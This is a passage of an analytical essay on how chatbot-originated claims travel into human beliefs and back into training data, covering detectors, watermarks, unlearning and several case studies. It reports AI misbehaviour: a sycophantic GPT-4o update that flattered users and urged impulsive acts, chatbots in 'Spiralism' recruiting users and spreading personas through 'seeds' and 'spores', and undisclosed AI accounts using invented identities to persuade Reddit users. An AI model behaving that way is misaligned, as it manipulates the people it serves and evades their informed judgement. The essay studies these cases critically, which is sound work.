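Graphite, citing another of its own studies, says that AI-written articles largely don't appear in Google and ChatGPT. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the AI-written share of cited pages, 16%, is well below Graphite's own figure of 50% for new articles. It is harder to tell whether search engines favour human writing, since 16% lies between Pew's figure for all English pages and Visokay and colleagues' figure for longer ones. Graphite has a commercial interest in the question because it advises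 companies on how to appear in search results.

The pages available to chatbots may also be skewed. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite earlier research that found reputable news sites are more likely than sites containing misinformation to block AI companies' crawlers. That could affect both search and training. For example, a chatbot may be unable to read a newspaper's careful article on cramps but still have access to the supplement shop's page.

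### Filtering with detectors

Detectors identify AI-written text very well when the model is given a simple prompt, but less well when it imitates a particular author. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages by known human authors and on passages by three AI models released in 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. The detectors missed at most 1% of the AI passages written from a short, plain prompt. When the models imitated a particular author after seeing five samples, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages, and 24% to 29% of those in scientific writing.

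Visokay and colleagues set the cut-off for the detector Open Pangram so that it would flag 1% of human texts in a benchmark as AI-written, but it flagged 4.5% of real English web pages from before 2022. The errors clustered on particular websites, apparently because page templates triggered the detector.

These rates give a rough estimate of what a filter would achieve. Of 1,000 English-only pages, about 328 contain AI text. A filter with 72% sensitivity would remove 236 of them and leave 92, and would also remove 30 human-written pages. The share of pages with AI text would drop from 33% to about 13%, a big improvement for a developer worried about style or quality. In other languages, the filter would miss nearly two thirds of the AI text.

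The filter helps less with beliefs. It removes accurate AI text, including any AI-written correction about magnesium, as well as false AI text, but it keeps the post the man wrote himself.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a more suitable use of detectors. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the student to show, claim by claim, that the cited sources support it. Text that passes may be restored. Staff use the detector only to choose which text to check, and the check would also catch a false claim that a student wrote unaided. Wiki Education often finds that the sources cited in chatbot text don't contain the claims, so this check is needed. Since March 2026, English Wikipedia has banned adding text from chatbots, with exceptions for AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting. Checking every claim by hand would take too long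 for billions of web pages.

### Watermarks and labels

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model leaves in text as it writes. In a simple version of a method proposed by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half before each word, and the model chooses favoured words more often. Someone writing without the key uses favoured words about half the time. If 130 of 200 words are favoured, the text almost certainly has the watermark, because chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one in 50,000 texts.

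The same preference is much harder to detect in a short post. In a 25-word post, a similar proportion would be 16 favoured words, but chance produces at least that many about one time in nine. Rewording also weakens the pattern, and retelling the answer from memory removes it. The method works only if the company builds it in, and people who run an openly released model on their own computers can usually switch it off.

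Labels that rely on self-disclosure have a different weakness, which is that people may not disclose their AI use. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints on the server medRxiv, includes an exploratory count of papers whose authors declared AI use. The share was 0.53% in 2023 and 3.61% in 2025. Elazar and Antoniak's figures for computer science in 2025 are several times higher. Medical researchers may use AI less, but it seems likely that many of them also didn't declare it.

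Platforms can label posts themselves, even years later. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of AI labels on social media images and video in the European Union, found them on older posts as well as new ones, and on a growing share of recent uploads. A late label on text would help people who open the original post, and search engines could take it into account, but it wouldn't appear on copies that developers had already downloaded.

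To help trace beliefs, a label would also have to show where an idea came from, not just that AI wrote the text. The man could state in his post that he got the idea from a chatbot. Readers could then recognise that his post and a colleague's share one source, and a developer could in principle count them as one too. If he leaves this out, no detector or watermark can supply it.

### Collections from before ChatGPT

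Developers can avoid most AI text by training on pages archived before late 2022. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector with few false positives, on 20,100 pages from snapshots taken before January 2022, and it flagged two. Pages that old can hardly contain beliefs that people got from ChatGPT. Training on them therefore also excludes posts in which people express such beliefs in their own words, which no detector can filter out.

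A model trained only on such a collection would lack information about later events and medical findings unless it searched the web, which includes the newer pages. Older pages also contain many human mistakes about magnesium. Developers often use AI-written examples in post-training too, which could reintroduce a chatbot's claims even if the earlier training data contained no AI-written text. An old collection is probably more useful for comparison than as the only training data for a product.

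Much of the interest in older text comes from worry about model collapse, a separate problem that Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. When each new model trains mainly on the previous model's output, rare words, facts and styles gradually disappear. Keeping the human text and adding AI text to it greatly reduces the effect. A belief can return to a model without any collapse. For example, a well-written human post about magnesium adds variety to the training data but may still repeat a chatbot's mistake. A collapsing model, by contrast, might lose an unusual mistake along with other rare material.

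### Retraining and unlearning

If a developer discovers that a model has learned a false claim, it can delete the documents that state the claim and retrain the model from scratch. This removes whatever the model learned from those documents, but retraining a large model is very expensive, and the developer has to find the documents first. A search for the chatbot's original wording would miss posts in which people put the claim in their own words. If 1,000 posts stated the claim and a search found 90% of them, the remaining 100 could be enough to teach the retrained model the claim if the subject is obscure.

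Unlearning takes less computation than retraining a model from scratch. The developer leaves the training data unchanged and adjusts the finished model to stop it producing certain material, for example by training it further to make that text less likely. Researchers have repeatedly recovered facts that unlearning seemed to have removed, either with a little more training or by compressing the model's parameters. Unlearning can also make the model less accurate on related subjects.

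These failures matter most when the aim is to keep a secret. A developer can correct a mistaken recommendation of magnesium without erasing every trace of it from the model, which would be much harder. The man's sister is better served by a model that can describe the recommendation and explain why it's wrong. Developers can teach a model the right answer in post-training, or put a reliable page into its search results, and then test whether it answers correctly.

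Neither method changes copies outside the developer's control. Common Crawl's archive is open, so other companies may already have copies of the forum post. People who have downloaded an openly released model can keep using the old version. The man's post also stays online, where the next crawl or search can find it, until he or the forum deletes it. Correcting the page as well as the model would prevent the model from picking up the error again. On a forum, one correcting reply below the original post may be enough, provided the crawler captures both.

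### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured how much the beliefs of one model's users change a later model's answers. The shares of AI text measure only how much text is AI-written, and the experiments on repetition use documents whose origin doesn't matter. In the equations of Acemoglu and colleagues, this effect is 1 − ρ, the weight that the AI's new output gives to people's current beliefs. Their conclusions depend heavily on this weight, and nobody has estimated it for a real chatbot.

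Comparing successive models wouldn't show whether chatbot users' posts had changed the newer model's answers. If the newer model recommends magnesium more often than its predecessor, the cause might be those posts, but it might also be a new medical trial, an advertising campaign or a change in post-training.

A small experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would randomly assign people to discuss either cramps or an unrelated subject with a chatbot, then ask all of them a week later to write a forum post about cramps in their own words. They would train two copies of a small model on the same pre-2022 text, adding one group's posts to each, and compare the models' answers about cramps. By varying the number of posts and the amount of older text on the subject, they could estimate how many believers' posts it takes to change a model's answer. The result might not hold for a commercial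 model trained on trillions of tokens, but it would show whether a belief like the man's can get into a model through posts that look entirely human.

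## Case reports of AI-made claims that travelled

Journalists and researchers have traced a few individual claims into or out of chatbots because each has a name or wording odd enough to search for, unlike a tip about magnesium. Two of the best-documented cases began in chatbots: a set of conspiracy claims that influencers posted as screenshots, and a quasi-religious belief called Spiralism. An invented eye disease and a meaningless scientific phrase began with people and reached chatbots later. Only a claim that begins in a chatbot can show the whole path from a conversation to other people's beliefs, but the disease and the phrase can show how text gets into AI systems and out again.

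### Screenshots from Uncensored AI

Two entrepreneurs in Omaha, Nebraska, founded the chatbot Uncensored AI in 2023 and promote it as a source of "unfiltered information". NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that the chatbot made several false claims, including that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged, that Israeli agents killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and that Donald Trump staged attempts on his own life. Thomas and Schumann (2026) report these findings for the broadcaster Euronews in *Uncensored AI* and add tests of their own.

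In the documented cases, an influencer asked the chatbot a question and posted a screenshot of the answer on X. Sulaiman Ahmed asked who it thought had killed Kirk, and the answer named Israeli intelligence or its proxies. The authorities have identified a 22-year-old man from Utah as the alleged killer. Matt Wallace asked about two of the attempts on Trump's life, and Mike Engleman posted an answer about illegal ballots.

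The chatbot supplied the wording, but the claims were already circulating. For more than five years, people had been saying that the 2020 election was rigged, and accusations against Israel spread soon after Kirk's death. The influencers may have believed the claims before they asked the chatbot, or may not have believed them at all. If either is true, the chatbot did not shape what they believed, and they used its answers to support the claims rather than to decide whether the claims were true.

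Together, the three have 3.4 million followers on X. That figure double-counts anyone who follows two of them, and most followers of an account never see a given post. If one in twenty saw a screenshot, it reached 170,000 people. NewsGuard and Euronews didn't measure whether the people who saw it believed it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of checkable facts a model gave best predicted how persuasive it was, and a one-line accusation contains hardly any. A screenshot like Ahmed's probably does more to reassure people who already suspect Israel than to persuade anyone else.

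Mediafax's *Ce este Uncensored AI* points out that people often present screenshots of the chatbot's answers as independent proof, as though a neutral system had confirmed a conspiracy theory. But when Euronews repeated a question, the chatbot usually produced a conspiracy theory and sometimes gave a more careful answer. A user can therefore keep asking until the wanted answer appears and post only that one. Even if a chatbot gave that answer just one time in five, ten attempts would have an 89% chance of producing it at least once. The same method therefore works with mainstream chatbots that seldom give such answers. Russian state media have also cited supposed ChatGPT responses as evidence for false claims, according to an earlier NewsGuard report.

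Correction should be easier here than in the case of the man with the leg cramps. The posts are public, and each screenshot shows where the answer came from, so a reply or a news article can address both the claim and the chatbot. There is no evidence of how the posts affected followers. An experiment could measure the chatbot's contribution by showing some people the accusation alone and others the accusation with the screenshot, then comparing their beliefs.

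### Spiralism

Spiralism began in long, personal conversations in which users asked chatbots about their identity or beliefs. The chatbots increasingly talked about spirals, recursion, hidden truths and rights for AI, and told some users they had a special part to play. Adele Lopez named the phenomenon and described it in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. She searched hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Cases multiplied in spring 2025, soon after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that many people found extremely flattering, though several companies' models could produce the same themes.

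The chatbots then often asked users to help spread the message, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a long retelling of an August 2026 report in The Verge. One person on Reddit urged readers to spread it through books, scientific papers, videos and music, and complained that people weren't helping because they didn't want to believe it.

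*Parasitic AI*, by CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates the risks of AI, reports that users took on a larger project in about 30% of cases. Some created a subreddit, a Discord server or a website, and others published long manifestos. Users also posted "seeds", texts meant to bring out the same behaviour in another person's chatbot, and "spores", which record a persona so that it can reappear elsewhere. A user could move a persona from GPT-4o to Claude with a spore. Similarly, one of the people studied by Mehta and colleagues carried a chatbot's personality from one conversation to the next.

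Lopez estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, on Reddit, Substack, LinkedIn, Discord and X. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism* rightly calls the number uncertain. The estimate would also leave out anyone who never posted. If all 10,000 were among half a billion weekly ChatGPT users, they would be one user in 50,000. Many of the accounts drew little engagement, which fits the complaint on Reddit and limits how many people they could persuade, however easily a chatbot can write more posts.

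This is the only one of the four cases in which many direct users clearly took up a belief from a chatbot and tried to pass it on. It is less clear how firmly they held it. Lopez described psychosis as the exception and many cases as fairly harmless. Dagens PS's *Spiralism* reports that the psychiatrist Joe Pierre doubts Spiralism is a real religion or sect. He sees it as a modern form of the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to attribute human qualities to a computer that talks like a person.

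Pierre's doubt matters for spread because a sect grows by recruiting members. Spiralism could have reached 10,000 people without any of them recruiting another, if the same few models led each of them separately to similar ideas. In the branching model, m would then be 0, and all 10,000 would be direct users. Alternatively, a small number of early users could have started most of the later cases with their posts. The similar language doesn't show which happened, since both would produce it. Researchers still need to identify people who got the ideas from other users, and much of the evidence for that is public, in dated posts. They could check how often an account had commented on Spiralist posts before publishing its own, although this would miss people who had only read them.

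A seed also differs from ordinary persuasion because someone who pastes it into their own chatbot starts a new conversation and becomes a direct user, so much of the persuasion still comes from the model. If most of the spread took this route, a developer could interrupt it by changing how the model responds, without finding anyone who had read the seed. The developer could not interrupt the spread of a manifesto that convinced readers directly.

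Some users attempted deliberate re-entry by aiming their posts at future training data as well as at readers. Spiralism is obscure enough that a modest number of documents might influence a model, but there seems to be no evidence that the attempt worked. Newer models can still fall into the same themes, though more cautiously, according to The Verge. They may not have learned the themes from the posts, because earlier models developed them before the posts existed. Testing this would require training two models, one with the posts and one without.

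### Bixonimania

*Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (*Nature*, 2026) reports that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a fake eye disease called bixonimania to find out whether AI systems would repeat it. She chose the name because it "sounded ridiculous". Any doctor should have noticed that something was wrong, because mania is a psychiatric term.

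She described the disease in preprints, papers posted online without peer review, and filled them with clues that it was fake. Their lead author supposedly worked at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, but neither the university nor the city exists. One paper thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*. Within weeks, chatbots were presenting the disease as real. Developers could not have trained new models on the preprints and released them that quickly, so the earliest answers probably came through live web search. The case was close to a real-world version of Yu and colleagues' simulation with the invented wristband.

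The preprints' style may have helped mislead the chatbots. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, on the site Nurse.org, quotes a researcher who found that models make more such errors when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it. Web searches match the words of a question, so a search for an invented word returns only pages about the invention. The model then has to recognise a joke about Starfleet Academy as a reason to distrust the medical claims in the same document. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that chatbots missed even such obvious signs.

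In the next documented step, three researchers at the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research in India cited the preprints as legitimate sources in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted the paper after the hoax came to light.

Nobody knows how many people heard about bixonimania from a chatbot. According to Nurse.org's headline, ChatGPT diagnosed thousands of people with it, but only OpenAI could count those conversations, and it doesn't seem to have published a figure. No patient is known to have believed they had the disease. The researchers in India at least took it seriously enough to cite it, although a person can cite a paper without reading it or having an opinion about its subject.

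We don't know how the authors found the preprints. They may have asked a chatbot for references, in which case a planted text passed through an AI system into the scientific literature. They could just as well have used an ordinary search. The retraction shows only that the citation was wrong. We would learn much more from this case if the authors said how they found the preprints, or kept their chat history.

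The bixonimania case shows that written citations can help a correction reach the places a claim has spread. The paper cited the preprints, so anyone who learned of the hoax could find the paper and tell the journal. A patient who had told a friend about the disease would have left no such record. Publicity about the hoax has probably done more to correct the claim than the retraction, because a search for bixonimania now finds articles that explain the hoax. A chatbot that reads those articles can answer correctly.

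Osmanovic Thunström couldn't debrief everyone who had received a wrong answer. The clues in the two preprints and the disease's ridiculous name limited the risk for human readers, but someone who heard of the disease from a chatbot might never have seen the preprints.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that resembles the name of a real imaging method, scanning electron microscopy. It seems to have come from a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls in *Bacteriological Reviews*, in which "vegetative" appears in one column and "electron microscopy" in the next. Software that converts scanned pages into text apparently read straight across the columns. A second mistake produced the phrase again in papers from 2017 and 2019. This was likely a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot,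 according to ZME Science.

Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, investigated how the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" got into language models. They gave models passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and later models produced the phrase, but earlier models didn't. Kevin Witzenberger, one of the researchers, says in Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* that this shows when the phrase entered the models. The team concluded that it probably came through Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use, which would also explain why Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced it.

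The phrase meanwhile spread in scientific papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reported in early 2025 that a Google Scholar search found nearly two dozen articles containing it or the similar "vegetative electron microscope". Investigators of research fraud treat such odd phrases as signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers. Two dozen is tiny compared with the millions of papers published each year, and the count doesn't show how many people read the phrase or noticed it.

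The phrase makes no claim, so there is hardly anything in it to believe, yet authors signed papers that contained it and reviewers let them through. Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about one of these papers, whose senior author edits for the publisher. Elsevier said it was content with the wording, but later issued a correction. Institutions can thus defend a mistake for a while without anyone being convinced by an argument for it.

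There is good evidence that the phrase, which came from human and scanning errors, entered language models, but it is only a plausible guess that the models helped to spread it among scientists. The articles from 2017 and 2019 appeared before GPT-3 and can't have taken the phrase from it. A later paper might have, but its authors could also have made the same translation error or copied an older paper. No author seems to have said that a chatbot supplied the words.

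The phrase remains in both published papers and AI models. Some publishers retracted affected papers, while others defended theirs. ADM+S found no easy fix for the models. A developer could remove every document containing the phrase from the training data, but that would also remove articles explaining that it is an error. The investigators call the phrase a "digital fossil", and Gizmodo quotes them as saying that such fossils are "nearly impossible to remove from our knowledge repositories".

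That is persuasive for archives but less so for what models write, since a developer that knows about the phrase can train a model to explain the mistake. Noticing the error is harder. This one stood out because no microscopist would use the phrase, whereas a model that had learned a slightly wrong dose of magnesium would state it in a normal sentence. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether they still produce the phrase.

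### Claims that nobody reported

All four cases became known because something about them travelled, and most AI-made claims presumably don't. Suppose chatbots start 1,000 false claims, each with one user, and each believer convinces half a person on average (m = 0.5). If the number of people each believer convinces follows a Poisson distribution, a claim ends with two believers on average, counting the user. Only about 14 of the 1,000 reach ten or more believers, and those average 13 each.

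Those 14 claims average 13 believers each, which implies an m of about 0.92. A journalist who heard only about them would estimate that correcting the user reaches 8% of the people who took up the belief, when the share across all 1,000 claims is 50%. A collection of well-documented cases can therefore make individual correction look nearly useless even if it reaches half of the people affected.

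Tests with questions chosen in advance avoid part of this problem, because they count the times a chatbot rejects a false claim as well as the times it repeats one. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes one such test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. They wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted and that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, and they passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

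The result is reassuring about planted claims that fact-checkers have already found, since a chatbot with web search could read the fact-check. It is less informative about a claim like bixonimania in its first weeks, when the hoax itself was the only material to read. Results also depend on how testers word their prompts. In January 2026, NewsGuard found that 11 leading AI tools repeated false claims on controversial news topics more than 28% of the time, but its audits include prompts that imitate someone trying to get a falsehood out of the model.

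Some chatbot errors also disappear before anyone documents them spreading. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. In one, most of the models wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. Some chatbots gave correct answers within days, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept giving wrong ones. Full Fact chose the 39 errors for their seriousness, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

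Selection can also hide beliefs that spread widely. Reporters look for claims that are false and strange, and investigators can search only for distinctive words. If a million people picked up a slightly mistaken belief about magnesium from chatbots and told their families, investigators would have no phrase to search for, and reporters would have little reason to write about it. Case reports therefore can't give even a rough upper limit on how common AI-shaped beliefs are. An estimate would have to start from a random sample of chatbot answers and follow each one forward, including those the user soon forgot.

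## Case reports of AI influence that was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after a few days because it flattered users too much. The same month, members of a Reddit forum learned that AI accounts had been arguing with them since November, and Reddit banned the accounts. People don't learn that a source influenced them just because it is removed, and being told doesn't restore their earlier beliefs. Retracted scientific papers are a useful comparison because researchers who rely on one leave a dated, signed record of doing so.

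| Case | Removing the source | Informing people | Restoring beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Done in about five days | Public posts only | No known attempt or measurement |
| AI accounts on Reddit | Accounts banned, copies of comments survive | Public notice after the experiment | No known attempt or measurement |
| Retracted papers | Usually still online, with a label | Public notices and a searchable database | Citations give an indirect measure |

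### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

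Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated GPT-4o complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI initially attributed this to a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

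OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That figure is closer to an upper limit than to a count of the people the update influenced. Some of them used other models or had finished using ChatGPT before Thursday, and many presumably asked for nothing that flattery could distort. OpenAI did not report how many people had used the new version, or how many had asked it about a personal decision.

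Neither account mentions writing to individual users or correcting anything the model had affirmed. The remedies, such as new tests before release and a choice of personalities, all concern future conversations. OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. Someone who asked for advice that Saturday therefore had no reason to suspect that the model was unusually likely to agree, unless they later saw the company's posts or news coverage.

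A correction would have been difficult to write because the updated model agreed with whatever people told it, rather than spreading one false claim. Suppose the man with the leg cramps had told it that his blood pressure tablets were to blame and that he meant to stop taking them. If the model had praised his courage, he would have believed this more firmly. The model would still have shaped his belief, but a public statement about blood pressure tablets would not have helped the woman who had asked about leaving her job.

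OpenAI could have shown a notice to everyone who had used the model on those days, though vague warnings did little in the debriefing experiments. It could also have offered users a second opinion on a conversation of their choice. The correcting model in the conspiracy experiments worked from this kind of transcript, and because users could decline the offer, no one would be corrected without their consent.

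The rollback may not have completely removed the source of the influence. Old chats keep the model's earlier messages, so if a user returned to one in May, the restored model would have continued from several pages of flattery. Mehta and colleagues found this kind of carry-over in their chat logs. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not say in either post whether it did anything about saved chats or memories from those five days.

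No published study appears to have measured what users believed before and after the rollback. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that could have formed part of such a study. It gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. If OpenAI had also asked both groups about a recent decision, and asked again a month later, it could have estimated how much the flattery changed users' answers and how much of that change lasted after the rollback.

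### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview

People who post on the Reddit forum r/changemyview state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich replied to these posts with comments written by language models, using accounts that appeared to belong to people. Some comments used the persona of a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, and one account used the persona of a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

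The sources give different counts of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, using an archive that the forum's moderators released. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783, and 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* gives more than 1,700. The archive may be incomplete, but none of the three sources explains the difference.

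The researchers measured persuasion by deltas. Their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports the share of comments that earned one.

| Who wrote the comment | Share earning a delta |
|---|---|
| AI given only the post | 17% |
| AI also given guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI trained on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
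| Human members | 3% |

These rates probably overstate how persuasive the AI was. They cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts that the accounts had answered by then, because the researchers excluded posts that had since disappeared from the forum. The Decoder reports 137 deltas in total, or 7.7% of 1,783 comments. That is still more than twice the human rate, but less than half the rate the draft reports for its two best versions. It isn't clear whether the human rate would also have dropped if the researchers had counted comments on posts that disappeared.

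A delta is a public statement made at the time, and the researchers didn't ask anyone whether their change of mind lasted. Every post in the experiment received some kind of AI comment, so there was no comparison group to show what even the posters would have believed without the AI. Those who gave the AI a delta might have changed their minds anyway after reading the human replies.

### Who learned about the experiment, and when

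The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March, after they had finished posting, with a draft of the results and a list of accounts. The moderators first complained to the university and waited for its answer. They told the forum's members on 26 April, 40 days after the researchers' message. By then, someone the AI had persuaded in November could have held the new opinion for about five months, or forgotten it.

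The moderators' notice, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), listed 13 accounts that were still active and gave examples of the false identities the AI had used. The researchers supplied an email address and a Reddit account for questions, so worried members had to make contact themselves. There seems to be no public record of anyone writing to the people who had awarded deltas, although this would have been much easier than writing to ChatGPT's users, since there were fewer than 150 deltas and each one shows a username.

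It was also unclear who was responsible for informing the participants. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform them "as much as possible", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, but its advice wasn't binding. The committee later issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, while describing the risks as minimal. The university then said that this researcher had left before the experiment began and that responsibility lay with the researchers, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish, but they remained anonymous, so members who wanted an individual explanation had only an email address to contact.

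The moderators locked the AI's comments and left them up for a time so that members could read them in context. Ordinary members can't reply to a locked comment, so someone who finds one through a search engine sees an invented survivor's story with no correction below it, unless a moderator has added one. Reddit banned the accounts, but the text survives in the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied, which anyone can download. It may also survive in training data. OpenAI has an agreement to train its models on Reddit's content (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025), but nobody has shown that these comments ended up in a model.

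### Readers who never posted

The forum has almost four million members, and most people who read a discussion there presumably don't comment. *Can AI Change Your View?* contains one hint that the AI reached these readers. The AI's accounts collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, which comes mainly from other users' votes, so they received many more votes than deltas. A vote shows that someone read the comment, but not that it persuaded them, since people also vote for arguments they already agree with.

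Neither the researchers nor the moderators could find these readers. Replies and deltas appear with a username, but Reddit doesn't show who voted or who only looked. Some visitors have no account, or arrive from a search engine and never return. Reddit may keep records of visits by logged-in members, but these wouldn't show whether someone had scrolled as far as the AI's comment, let alone believed it.

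A public notice was therefore the only way to inform them. The notice on r/changemyview drew about 1,500 comments and news coverage in several countries, so it probably reached many regular members. But readers could apply it to their own beliefs only if they remembered which account had made an argument they read months earlier. Greene and Murphy found such memories unreliable after just a week.

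Readers also couldn't tell from the notice which of their beliefs to reconsider. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity and 75% appealed to an outside source such as a law or a study. (A language model classified the comments, and the researchers checked samples.) A reader who learns that a shelter worker was invented loses that worker's experience as a reason for a belief, but can still rely on any real study a comment cited. Jaidka and Ahmed did not check the comments' facts, so nobody knows how many of the opinion changes were for the worse.

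### Papers that stay in use after retraction

The researchers took their draft offline within days of the notice, but Retraction Watch had kept a copy, and news reports had already repeated the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. A year later, Jaidka and Ahmed cited the draft and told readers that it had been taken down, although scientists who cite a retracted paper rarely mention the retraction.

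A journal that retracts a paper usually leaves it online with a label and publishes a notice explaining what was wrong. Authors can also look up retractions in the Retraction Watch Database, which listed more than 58,000 in May 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025). Retracting a paper can therefore also inform its readers, provided that they return to it before they use it again.

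In a 2021 study, Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined citations of 7,813 retracted biomedical papers. They found 13,252 passages that cited one of these papers after its retraction, and only 722 of them (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. Citing authors also discussed the papers in much the same way as before the retraction.

The 5.4% is good evidence that retracted findings stay in circulation without a warning, but it doesn't measure how many scientists knew about the retraction. An author who learns of a retraction will often drop the paper, which leaves no citation to count. Suppose 100 authors planned to cite a paper, 80 heard about the retraction and left it out, one cited it with a warning, and 19 cited it without knowing. Only 5% of the citations would mention the retraction, although 81 of the 100 authors had taken it into account. Some citing papers were also probably finished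 before the retraction and published after it.

A weaker warning may leave even more in circulation. An item that ran alongside Retraction Watch's *Genentech authors flip PNAS study from corrected to retracted* describes a COVID-19 paper with 36 citations, 12 of which came after the journal had published an expression of concern, a notice that a paper may have a problem. The corresponding author says his team found small statistical errors in December 2023 and submitted a correction immediately. More than a year later, the journal still hadn't published it. A chatbot's maker doesn't have to wait for an intermediary like the journal to correct an error in its own product.

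Citations can also last longer than claims passed on in conversation. A scientist can keep copying a reference from an old list for ten years without thinking about the finding again, whereas the man's sister may forget about magnesium. But the scientist can check in a minute whether the paper has been withdrawn, while the sister has no title to look up.
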